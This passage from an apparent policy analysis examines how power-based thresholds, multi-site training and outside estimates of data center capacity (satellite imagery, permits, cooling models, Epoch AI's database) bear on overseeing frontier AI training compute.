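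All four rows assume 8-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation, which may suit some of these chips better than others. For many sites, Epoch AI infers the chips from the owner and the opening date, so the ratios partly reflect its assumptions. But the ratios differ enough that ranking sites by power can give a different order from ranking them by compute. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had more IT power than Colossus 2 (1,037 MW against 946 MW) but only about three quarters of its compute. Sites with Chinese chips have even less compute per megawatt than New Carlisle.

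Computing per watt has been increasing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI clusters had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year while their power needs had doubled, so performance per watt improved by about 25 percent a year. Figures for OpenAI suggest somewhat faster improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's power use rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its compute rose from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. That is an improvement of about a third a year in compute per watt, although the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates and the 0.2 GW is heavily rounded.

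At 25 percent growth a year, the compute that a fixed number of megawatts can power doubles in about three years. A legal threshold in megawatts that is meant to catch every site able to train a model above 10^26 FLOP will therefore miss more of them over time. A government that had set the threshold at 27 MW of IT power, based on H100s, would now miss sites of 13 to 27 MW that can do the same run. It would have to lower the threshold every year or two to keep the rule's coverage constant.

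If the aim is to cover only frontier training, the same threshold becomes stricter over time, because frontier compute grows faster than chip efficiency. The power of leading clusters doubles every year, so if the threshold starts at the leading cluster's power, a site that just meets it has half the leading cluster's power after one year and a quarter after two. The threshold therefore covers more and more sites far from the frontier. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so this trend has, if anything, accelerated.

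An owner can also replace the chips in an existing building. If the H100 site in the worked example switched to the chips used in Colossus 2, and could cool them, its 90-day limit would rise from 3.7 × 10^26 to 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but its entry in a register of power capacity would not change. An overseer that collects only power capacity would need at least the type and year of the hardware to correct for this.

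### The largest known training runs

The largest training run with a published estimate in these sources is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* called it the largest run to date and put it at about a hundredth of a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the worked example's assumptions, a run of that size takes 135 MW of IT power with H100s. With the chips in Colossus 2, it takes 79 MW, or 95 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, so it would now fit into a mid-sized data center.

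The biggest sites have since grown far beyond it. Using all of its 1.11 million H100e at 35 percent utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in about eight days, and in 90 days it could perform 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A site's capacity doesn't show whether any developer has used it this way, or how much compute went into a particular model. For the leading models of 2026, that amount remains largely unknown outside the companies that trained them.

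A training run may be smaller than the developer's capacity would allow. For example, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that extra training after pre-training improved its models, but scaling that training up further would have delayed the release. Epoch AI expected the next flagship, GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

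In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that if the trend held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million in early 2027. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for the site that QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million. If these projections are roughly right, the largest run of late 2027 would not fit into any one of these sites, and its developer would have to combine several.

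### Several users and many jobs at one site

Companies often share a site, whereas the calculation so far has assumed that a single training run uses all of it. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic and Cursor. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 use Lake Mariner, in New York State, and OpenAI and Microsoft share Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. How the users divide a site is usually secret. If the three users of Colossus 2 had equal shares, each could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is still 20 times the American threshold. Sharing therefore matters more for judging who is at the frontier than for judging whom the law could cover.

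A single user also divides its chips between several jobs. Besides training, a developer runs finished models for customers (inference), tests new ideas on smaller models and generates artificial training data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between inference and research and development in 2025, while the share for research and development was higher in 2024.

Even within research and development, most of the money goes to something other than the final training runs that produce released models. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, with the research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million. Much of the spending reported as training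 must therefore have gone to experiments or to models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu checked whether the same pattern holds at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They converted the compute used to train each company's released models into dollars, using the ranges for utilisation and price given above, and compared it with the disclosed spending of about a quarter earlier. Final training runs came to 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

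The figure for MiniMax is uncertain. About 40 percent of its training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to about 12 percent. All three figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Final runs tend to keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the operations is probably higher.

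If half of a developer's compute goes to research and development, and 10 to 23 percent of that goes to final runs, then final runs take up roughly 5 to 11 percent of the total. This estimate is rough at best because it combines figures from different companies and years. It is also an average across all of a developer's sites, so a final run could use much more than a tenth of a particular site. A developer might use its largest site entirely for one run for three months and serve its customers from other sites, without changing the yearly average.

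Many AI sites may play no part in frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers and others.

Capacity is therefore much better evidence that a training run did not happen at a site than that one did. If a site could perform at most 10^25 FLOP in the time available, an overseer can rule out a 10^26 FLOP run carried out entirely at that site. If it could perform 10^27 FLOP, the run may have taken place there, or the computing power may have been used to answer customers' questions.

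To rule a site out safely, the overseer would have to use generous assumptions instead of typical ones. With the density of Lake Mariner's chips, 35 percent utilisation and a full year, a little over 3 MW of IT power is enough for 10^26 FLOP. The worked example's 27 MW is a reasonable guide to the site size at which such a run is practical, but a poor basis for declaring smaller sites harmless.

### One run at several sites

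A developer can also divide a single run between sites. The simplest way is data parallelism. In each step of training, the model processes a batch of data, and the computers calculate how to adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). With data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments before the next step, so that all copies stay identical.

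Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby data center buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what such methods mean for governance, classifies OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single site. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method by training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia has also added support for this kind of training to its software, so developers without Google's engineering staff can use it.

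The largest known project of this kind is Microsoft's. In late 2025 the company announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre-optic network that is supposed to let the two sites, and later others, work on one training job. Microsoft says it has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network. It says the sites are far apart because no single place has enough land and power.

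In its promotional account, Microsoft names no model that it or OpenAI has trained across both sites. Microsoft executive Mark Russinovich said that the company had grown large enough to need to be able to train across several regions, and that others had not faced this problem because they were not yet that large. But Epoch AI records no computing capacity in Wisconsin until April 2026, so a large joint run in late 2025 is very unlikely. Such a run was possible by autumn 2026, when Atlanta had about 770,000 H100e and Wisconsin about 450,000, together slightly more than Colossus 2 had in early November.

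Distance between sites is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days. Each step would take around five seconds, so the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5 percent. Light would travel around the whole ring in only 24 milliseconds.

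The harder requirement is bandwidth. For a model of that size, each link would have to carry six petabits per second in each direction, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. It concludes that the run is technically feasible.

This design exists only on paper. Nvidia's test used a model about 200 times smaller and two sites rather than 23. Epoch AI lists reasons for preferring a single campus: each link adds a point of failure, the software becomes more complicated, and the builder needs permits in many jurisdictions. It expects companies to build sites of up to about a gigawatt first and to link sites when they can't get enough power in one place.

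The smallest site in the design would still have 300 MW, so an overseer who set a threshold of 100 MW would cover all 23 sites. But an official who looked at each site separately would underestimate the size of the training run by a factor of 12 to 33.

Ordinary internet connections are far slower than dedicated fibre. Over a business connection of 10 gigabits per second, sites could exchange the adjustments for a model of only about 560 million parameters within a second. Developers who train over the internet therefore use methods that need less communication. With DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains on its own for up to 500 steps before it exchanges results. The model learns less efficiently as the number of sites grows, and going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

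Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. The largest active network it found sustained 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold. Decentralized runs have grown 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI considers that unlikely this decade, because the networks would have trouble finding enough chips.

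Distributed training methods may matter sooner for companies that own large sites, because these methods make training more tolerant of failures and allow the use of older hardware. Google's researchers are still developing them, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which a site can do with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The site only has to receive new parameters from time to time and send back its results. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 computers took part over the internet, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

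A site that only generates attempts does much the same work as one that answers customers, so an outside observer would have difficulty telling them apart. As developers put more of their compute into this stage, more of a model's training could happen at sites that look like inference sites.

### Adding linked sites together

A site's capacity limits a training run only if the whole run takes place there, so an overseer has to add up all the sites that a developer could combine. For example, Google's sites in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles (24 kilometres) from each other, and Google is upgrading the region's network with high-bandwidth fibre, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. That distance exceeds Epoch AI's 10-kilometre rule of thumb, and Epoch AI lists the sites separately, with about 160,000, 140,000 and 80,000 H100e in mid-2026.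 None of the three would be among the five largest AI sites, but together they could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Public data rarely show which sites are linked. Satellite images don't reveal whether a fibre connects two campuses or how much data it can carry, and Epoch AI notes that even the buildings it groups as one data center may not be networked. Laws that define linked sites could fill part of this gap if they also required operators to disclose these connections.

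Until then, an overseer could add up all the compute a developer uses, wherever it is. At the end of 2025, the largest site that OpenAI used was Fairwater Atlanta, with 370,000 H100e, enough for 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days if Microsoft had let OpenAI use all of it. OpenAI's total of 1.74 million H100e would have been enough for 9 × 10^27 FLOP in the same period. The total is a safer upper limit but an unrealistic one, since about half of OpenAI's compute was used for inference.

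Training one model across several sites would be even less realistic for Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips in New Carlisle, Nvidia's in Memphis and Google's at Lake Mariner. Epoch AI thinks engineers could make a run work across different kinds of hardware with considerable effort, but a developer with several hundred thousand matching chips at one site has little reason to try.

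## How accurately can outsiders measure an AI data center?

A total for a developer's sites is useful only if the figure for each site is roughly right. For many of the largest AI sites, the only detailed public figures are estimates by people who have never been inside. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed set and explains its method step by step. Its researchers can usually tell where a large site is and how far construction has progressed, and can estimate its IT power fairly well. They often have to guess which chips are inside, and sometimes they don't know who uses them.

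### Finding the sites

Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. Its researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

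A news report may name only a city or county. In the Mississippi case, the researchers knew some of the sites were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found buildings that could be data centers and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. When a satellite search fails, a permit document often gives the address.

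Measuring a data center from outside usually starts with a tip. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Outside datasets therefore over-represent sites that someone has already reported. This is a minor problem for campuses of several hundred megawatts, which attract attention, but a bigger one for sites below 100 MW.

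### Reading images and permits

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment sits around the building or on its roof, and from above it looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of smaller boxes along the building. A substation near the site lowers the grid's voltage. In the United States, the substation is usually an open concrete lot with transformers and cables, while in China and the Gulf states it is often inside a building.

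Image resolution limits what an analyst can see. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. FAS reports that a recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars. For some sites, Epoch AI also uses video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a building is operating.

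Permits contain information that images don't show. Because diesel generators pollute the air, a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size their generators for the site's peak demand, so the total capacity is a first estimate of facility power. This estimate can be too low, because some operators install much less backup, especially at the largest AI sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. However, local governments differ in what they publish, and a company may change its plans after filing.

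Companies and utilities sometimes volunteer figures too. In July 2024, the utility in Memphis published a satellite image of xAI's first Colossus site that marked an 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second. FAS argues that an analyst could have inferred another 150 MW from its size, and the utility announced that it expected to supply that amount.

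### From cooling units to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more hardware than it can cool. Epoch AI uses this to estimate power from the outside:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's cooling capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the unit's floor space. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment must also remove. Peak PUE, the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, is slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling needs more power on hot days.

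A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these numbers to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW using standard industry conversions. The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

This confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, the building's IT power could be anywhere from 175 to 210 MW. The hardware may also use less power than the cooling equipment can handle.

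If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they can calculate its power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 is the same allowance for network switches as in the H100 example. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 210 MW of servers, which gives about 240 MW of IT power. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it, because companies rarely disclose the number of chips.

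### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, including Omaha, and calls its estimates in both near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's prediction with a different reference value, such as an IT power estimate based on the number of chips. The predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was higher before the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data, and some of the reference values are estimates. A stricter test would compare the model's predictions with measured values at sites not used for tuning. Cooling product specifications also leave room for larger errors, since a unit's true capacity can be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

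Epoch AI's general margin of a factor of 1.4 is therefore the safer guide, and it should hold for about 80 percent of Epoch's IT power figures. For a site listed at 100 MW, the margin gives a range of 71 to 140 MW. If errors in both directions are equally likely, a site listed at 140 MW still has about a 10 percent chance of being below 100 MW. An official could reasonably use such an estimate to decide which sites to ask about, but a company whose site is estimated to be just above a legal threshold would have good grounds to dispute it.

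Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of facility power per building, based on company statements, cooling equipment, chips and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The campus has eight buildings, so choosing 190 MW instead would have added more than 340 MW to the total, as much as a large data center. Abilene is among the most closely watched sites, and few others have this much evidence.

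The most serious error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. The relationship between fans and cooling capacity is different for the two types of equipment, and the model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW. The researchers noticed the mistake because this figure was absurdly high for a building of that size. Without a second source, they might not notice a similar mistake that made a 150 MW building look like a 250 MW one.

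FAS illustrated the method with Colossus, for which it says Epoch AI's estimates also ranged widely, from about 200 to 500 MW. FAS considers these estimates consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would also have been consistent with 220 or 450 MW.

Some of these errors cancel out in Epoch AI's total of 15.7 GW for its 99 sites. If the errors were independent, the total would probably be within 10 percent of the true value. But many of the estimates use the same cooling model and overhead factors, and a mistake in one of these would push every estimate that uses it in the same direction.

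### Construction progress and forecasts

Construction is easier to observe than power, and images can contradict a company's own account. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. An image from the day before, which FAS examined, shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

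It is harder to tell whether a finished building is in use. In March 2026, Epoch AI noted that buildings 3 and 4 in Abilene looked complete but had fewer cars parked beside them than buildings 1 and 2. It counted only buildings 1 and 2 as operational, with 206 MW of IT power.

Because such evidence arrives irregularly, the figures in the database change in jumps. Epoch AI raised Abilene's IT power from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October 2026 and to 824 MW on 1 November. The first change corrected the earlier figure, so the database had probably understated the campus's power for some time before that.

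Forecasts have been less reliable than measurements. When it launched the database in November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The table compares those dates with the estimates of late November 2026, converted from IT power with a PUE of 1.4 for Abilene and 1.2 for the others:

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power in late November 2026 |
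|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | About 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | About 1,500 MW |
| Fayetteville, now Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 760 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 810 MW |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | About 1,150 MW |

Three of the five sites have passed 1 GW, and Abilene did so about three months late if the dates in the database are right. Prometheus was well short of Epoch AI's forecast, which GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported as growth from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If the forecast was for facility power, the site had reached only about 60 percent of it.

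Some of the shortfall may come from corrected power estimates rather than slow construction. The forecasts also tend to be optimistic by design, since Epoch AI defines these milestones as the earliest point when it expects a site to have reached the threshold. Its forecast of computing capacity for Colossus 2 was much better. It predicted 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and by the end of November it estimated 1.475 million.

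An overseer could use such forecasts to plan inspections a year ahead if the schedule allows for delays of several months. Permits are the main evidence for planning further ahead, but construction can stop. For example, images showed that work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin paused in January 2025. The launch forecast had the whole site operating by September 2027, but Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

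### How much of the world's AI compute the dataset covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. By number, the tracked sites are a tiny fraction of all facilities.

To calculate the share, the researchers divide the compute at the tracked sites by an estimate of all the AI compute in the world. The world estimate comes from their own database of chip sales, which tracks shipments and revenue for the major chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. When the database was released in January 2026, its estimate of the world total was more than 15 million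 H100e.

Both numbers in the division are therefore uncertain, which explains the wide interval. Unlisted sites have more than twice the compute of listed ones if the true coverage is 30 percent, but only about a quarter as much if it is 79 percent. The two numbers are also connected, because Epoch AI uses the previous quarter's chip sales to guess which chips are in a new building. An error in the sales data could affect both numbers and be partly hidden as a result.

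Sold chips aren't necessarily in use, either. They may be in transit or waiting for a building with enough power. Epoch AI's compute estimates assume a one-quarter delay between sale and deployment. If the delay is longer, less compute is running worldwide and the database covers a larger share of it.

At its launch in November 2025, the database contained 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI put at roughly 15 percent of the world total. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites. The later additions have raised the share only slightly, partly because the world total keeps growing and partly because the researchers look for the largest sites first. They also mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024, which will keep much of the older hardware out of the database.

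### The 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers

Outsiders learn much less when they rely on what owners choose to publish, as an earlier dataset shows. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of data centers, and three colleagues collected information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance at the time. They found most of these systems through automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers.

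They estimated that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. To check this, they compared the chips in it with public estimates of how many chips manufacturers had made and how many the big companies owned. The dataset included about 830,000 of an estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, but less than 4 percent of the chips Google designs. It included 43 percent of the H100s Meta said it owned, 5 percent of Google's H100s and none of Apple's.

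These differences follow from the companies' incentives. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicity about successful projects, while a company that builds chips for its own use has less reason to announce where those chips are. Owners may also report only their largest systems. Pilz and colleagues therefore did not analyse the shares of individual companies or chip types, and they warned that adding one system could considerably change the overall distribution.

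They also checked the 25 largest known training runs. For about half of these, the dataset contained a supercomputer that the developer had used or could plausibly have used, but they found official confirmation for only a third. The unmatched runs included those for GPT-4o and three versions of Claude. So in early 2025, a researcher using only public information could not tell where developers had trained about half of these models.

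Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes the continuation of this dataset under a new name. The dataset has over 500 entries, five times as many as the newer database of AI sites. The newer database still covers a larger share of compute, partly because a cooling plant is visible whether or not its owner has announced it, and partly because AI companies have since concentrated a lot of compute in a few very large new sites. The coverage figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers calculated them for different years and used different estimates of total compute.

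### What the ranking of the largest sites can show

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the three largest sites by current IT power as New Carlisle with about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 with about 946 MW and Abilene with about 824 MW. The order is uncertain because the estimates can be off by up to a factor of 1.4 in most cases. If the errors at the two leading sites are unrelated and typical of the database, there was about a 60 percent chance that New Carlisle was larger than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard building, so the figure for New Carlisle probably depends more on permits and company information than the figures for the other two sites do.

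The sites' sizes are much more certain than their ranking. Even if the researchers overestimated Abilene's IT power by a factor of 1.4, it would still be 589 MW. An overseer who only needs to know which sites could host one of the largest training runs can use the list with some confidence.

The ranking also changes fast. Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months. By the end of November, Colossus 2 had moved into first place. By planned final capacity, Fairwater Wisconsin leads with 2,263 MW in 2028, and Abilene, for which the database lists no further planned growth, isn't among the top five.

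A different definition of a site produces a different list. *Data Centers 2026*, an article in the newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that SemiAnalysis puts Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, at the top. SemiAnalysis combines several campuses in each cluster and includes ordinary cloud computing. It estimates that the Columbus cluster has more than 1 GW of computing capacity, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Both lists are valid for different purposes. The regional total may be the better measure for a training run that could use several linked campuses, while an inspector with a warrant for one address needs the figure for that campus.

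### Chips, users and workloads

In late 2024 Pilz and Lennart Heim argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts can hardly determine the type of chip, the number of chips or the power consumption from them. FAS calls this assessment conservative and says images can verify construction progress and approximate capacity. It agrees that images cannot show the hardware inside a finished building, though pictures taken during construction may show how many rows of racks the owner has planned.

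Epoch AI therefore infers the hardware at most sites from the owner and the opening date. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of the two versions of Google's chips that were new at the time. It then calculates the number of chips from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead is the 1.14 from the earlier formula. For non-Nvidia hardware, the researchers use a combined ratio of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia system. A chip count obtained this way adds two assumptions to the power estimate but no new evidence about the site, so its error is normally larger.

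In November 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. Its estimate of the site's compute fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Such large revisions are less likely where the owner's choice of chips is well known.

These calculations depend partly on who owns the chips, and Epoch AI derives some of its ownership data from its own analysis of the sites. Its figures for xAI's chips, for instance, come from its estimates for xAI's data centers. To avoid circular reasoning, it infers what is at a site using only ownership data that is independent of its site analysis.

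The database's entries for 96 sites, as of 27 November 2026, indicate which facts outsiders can usually obtain. Epoch AI marks owners and users as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and it marks chip types and numbers as disclosed or estimated:

| Information | Main evidence | Sites with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Street address | Public records | 82 of 96 |
| IT power | Cooling equipment, permits, chips, company statements | 96 of 96 |
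| Compute in H100e | Usually inferred from power, owner and date | 96 of 96 |
| Owner of the chips | Company statements, permits, news reports | 86 of 96 |
| AI developer using the chips | Company statements, news reports | 71 of 96 |
| Division between training and other work | None | Not recorded |

Some entries are uncertain. In October 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta as both owner and user of the chips planned for the QTS site in Cedar Rapids, but marked both entries as speculative. An official who wanted to send Meta a notice about that site would first need better evidence.

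Outsiders have almost no evidence of the computing work done inside a data center. FAS notes that little changes on the surface once a site is complete, and that parked cars show only that staff are present. Thermal images could help show whether the equipment is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them with pixels of 3.5 metres, and FAS recommends testing this on operating data centers. A heat measurement might give a closer estimate of a site's actual power use than its capacity does, but it would not identify the customer or the model. To identify those, an overseer would need records from the companies that own and rent the chips.

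## Which enterprise, rented and smaller sites do the figures miss?

Epoch AI's database leaves out roughly half of the world's AI compute. For the rest of the industry, market research firms know most about buildings whose owners rent out space and least about those that companies run for themselves. Estimates of capacity at the self-run sites depend on how a source defines "enterprise".

### Two meanings of "enterprise"

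Pilz and Heim put about 60 percent of the world's hardware in enterprise sites, which in their count include hyperscalers' own sites, and 40 percent in colocation. Synergy Research Group instead puts everything that hyperscalers run, in owned or leased buildings, into one category. Its other two categories are colocation space rented to everyone else and "on-premise" sites that ordinary companies run for themselves.

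Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators and Colocation Continue to Drive Huge Changes* (2024) gave the shares of world capacity for mid-2024, and TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* has Synergy's hyperscale share for early 2025. The newest figures, from Synergy Research Group itself, are for the end of 2025:

| Date | Hyperscale, owned or leased | Other colocation | On-premises |
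|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Early 2025 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| End of 2025 | 48% | 20% | 32% |

At the end of 2025, hyperscalers owned the buildings for almost 60 percent of their capacity, or about 29 percent of the world total. Adding the 32 percent in on-premises sites gives 61 percent for enterprise sites as Pilz and Heim define them, near the middle of their range of 50 to 70 percent. The close match is partly luck, because Pilz and Heim took their range from a 2019 publication by 451 Research, and Synergy estimates that on-premises sites alone had 56 percent of capacity in 2018.

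Reading Pilz and Heim's 60 percent as the server rooms of banks and hospitals would overstate the poorly documented part of the industry by a factor of almost two. Adding Synergy's 48 percent for hyperscale to Pilz and Heim's 40 percent for colocation understates that part, because it counts hyperscalers' leased buildings twice and leaves only 12 percent for companies' own sites.

The analytics firm DatacenterHawk disagrees with Synergy about how much hyperscalers own. According to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), a Greek report on DatacenterHawk's figures, hyperscalers lease 52 GW and own 39 GW in 2026, so they own 43 percent of their capacity. DatacenterHawk's colocation total includes space that tenants have leased in advance, so some of the 52 GW may not exist yet. If 43 percent is right, self-owned sites have about 53 percent of world capacity,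 which is still within Pilz and Heim's range.

Synergy expects the on-premises share to keep falling by about two percentage points a year, to 19 percent in 2031. In 2024 it forecast that the share would fall by almost three points a year while on-premises capacity stayed flat. It now expects a slower decline because companies have started to buy AI hardware for their own buildings.

### Why colocation is easiest to count

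To market their space, colocation operators have to tell prospective tenants where a building is and how much power it can supply, so analysts can get that information too. Synergy follows more than 320 colocation companies every quarter. DatacenterHawk also gives a worldwide vacancy rate, which InfoCom reports as 1.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

A bank doesn't market space in its own data center, so it has little reason to publish the data center's size. Synergy estimates on-premises capacity from its data on hardware sales. Such an estimate can give a total for a country or the world, but it can't show where the sites are or how many exceed 10 MW.

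Pilz and Heim scaled up counts from two colocation directories to get their reference totals for all data centers, so those totals are sensitive to this gap. If on-premises sites are about a tenth the size of colocation sites, Synergy's shares for the end of 2025 imply about 320 on-premises sites for every 39 rented ones. The multiplier for a colocation count would then be about 9 instead of the 2.5 that Pilz and Heim used, and the two directories would imply about 20,000 and 78,000 data centers worldwide instead of 5,500 and 21,000.

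The higher totals indicate how much the estimate depends on one uncertain share. They aren't better estimates, because many of the extra sites would be server rooms below 0.1 MW, which Pilz and Heim did not mean to include.

### AI compute outside the largest companies

For frontier training, who has the AI chips matters more than who has the servers, and AI chips are much more concentrated. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that six American companies' data centers used about 118 TWh of electricity in 2024. That is 28 percent of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centers. Five of the six (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

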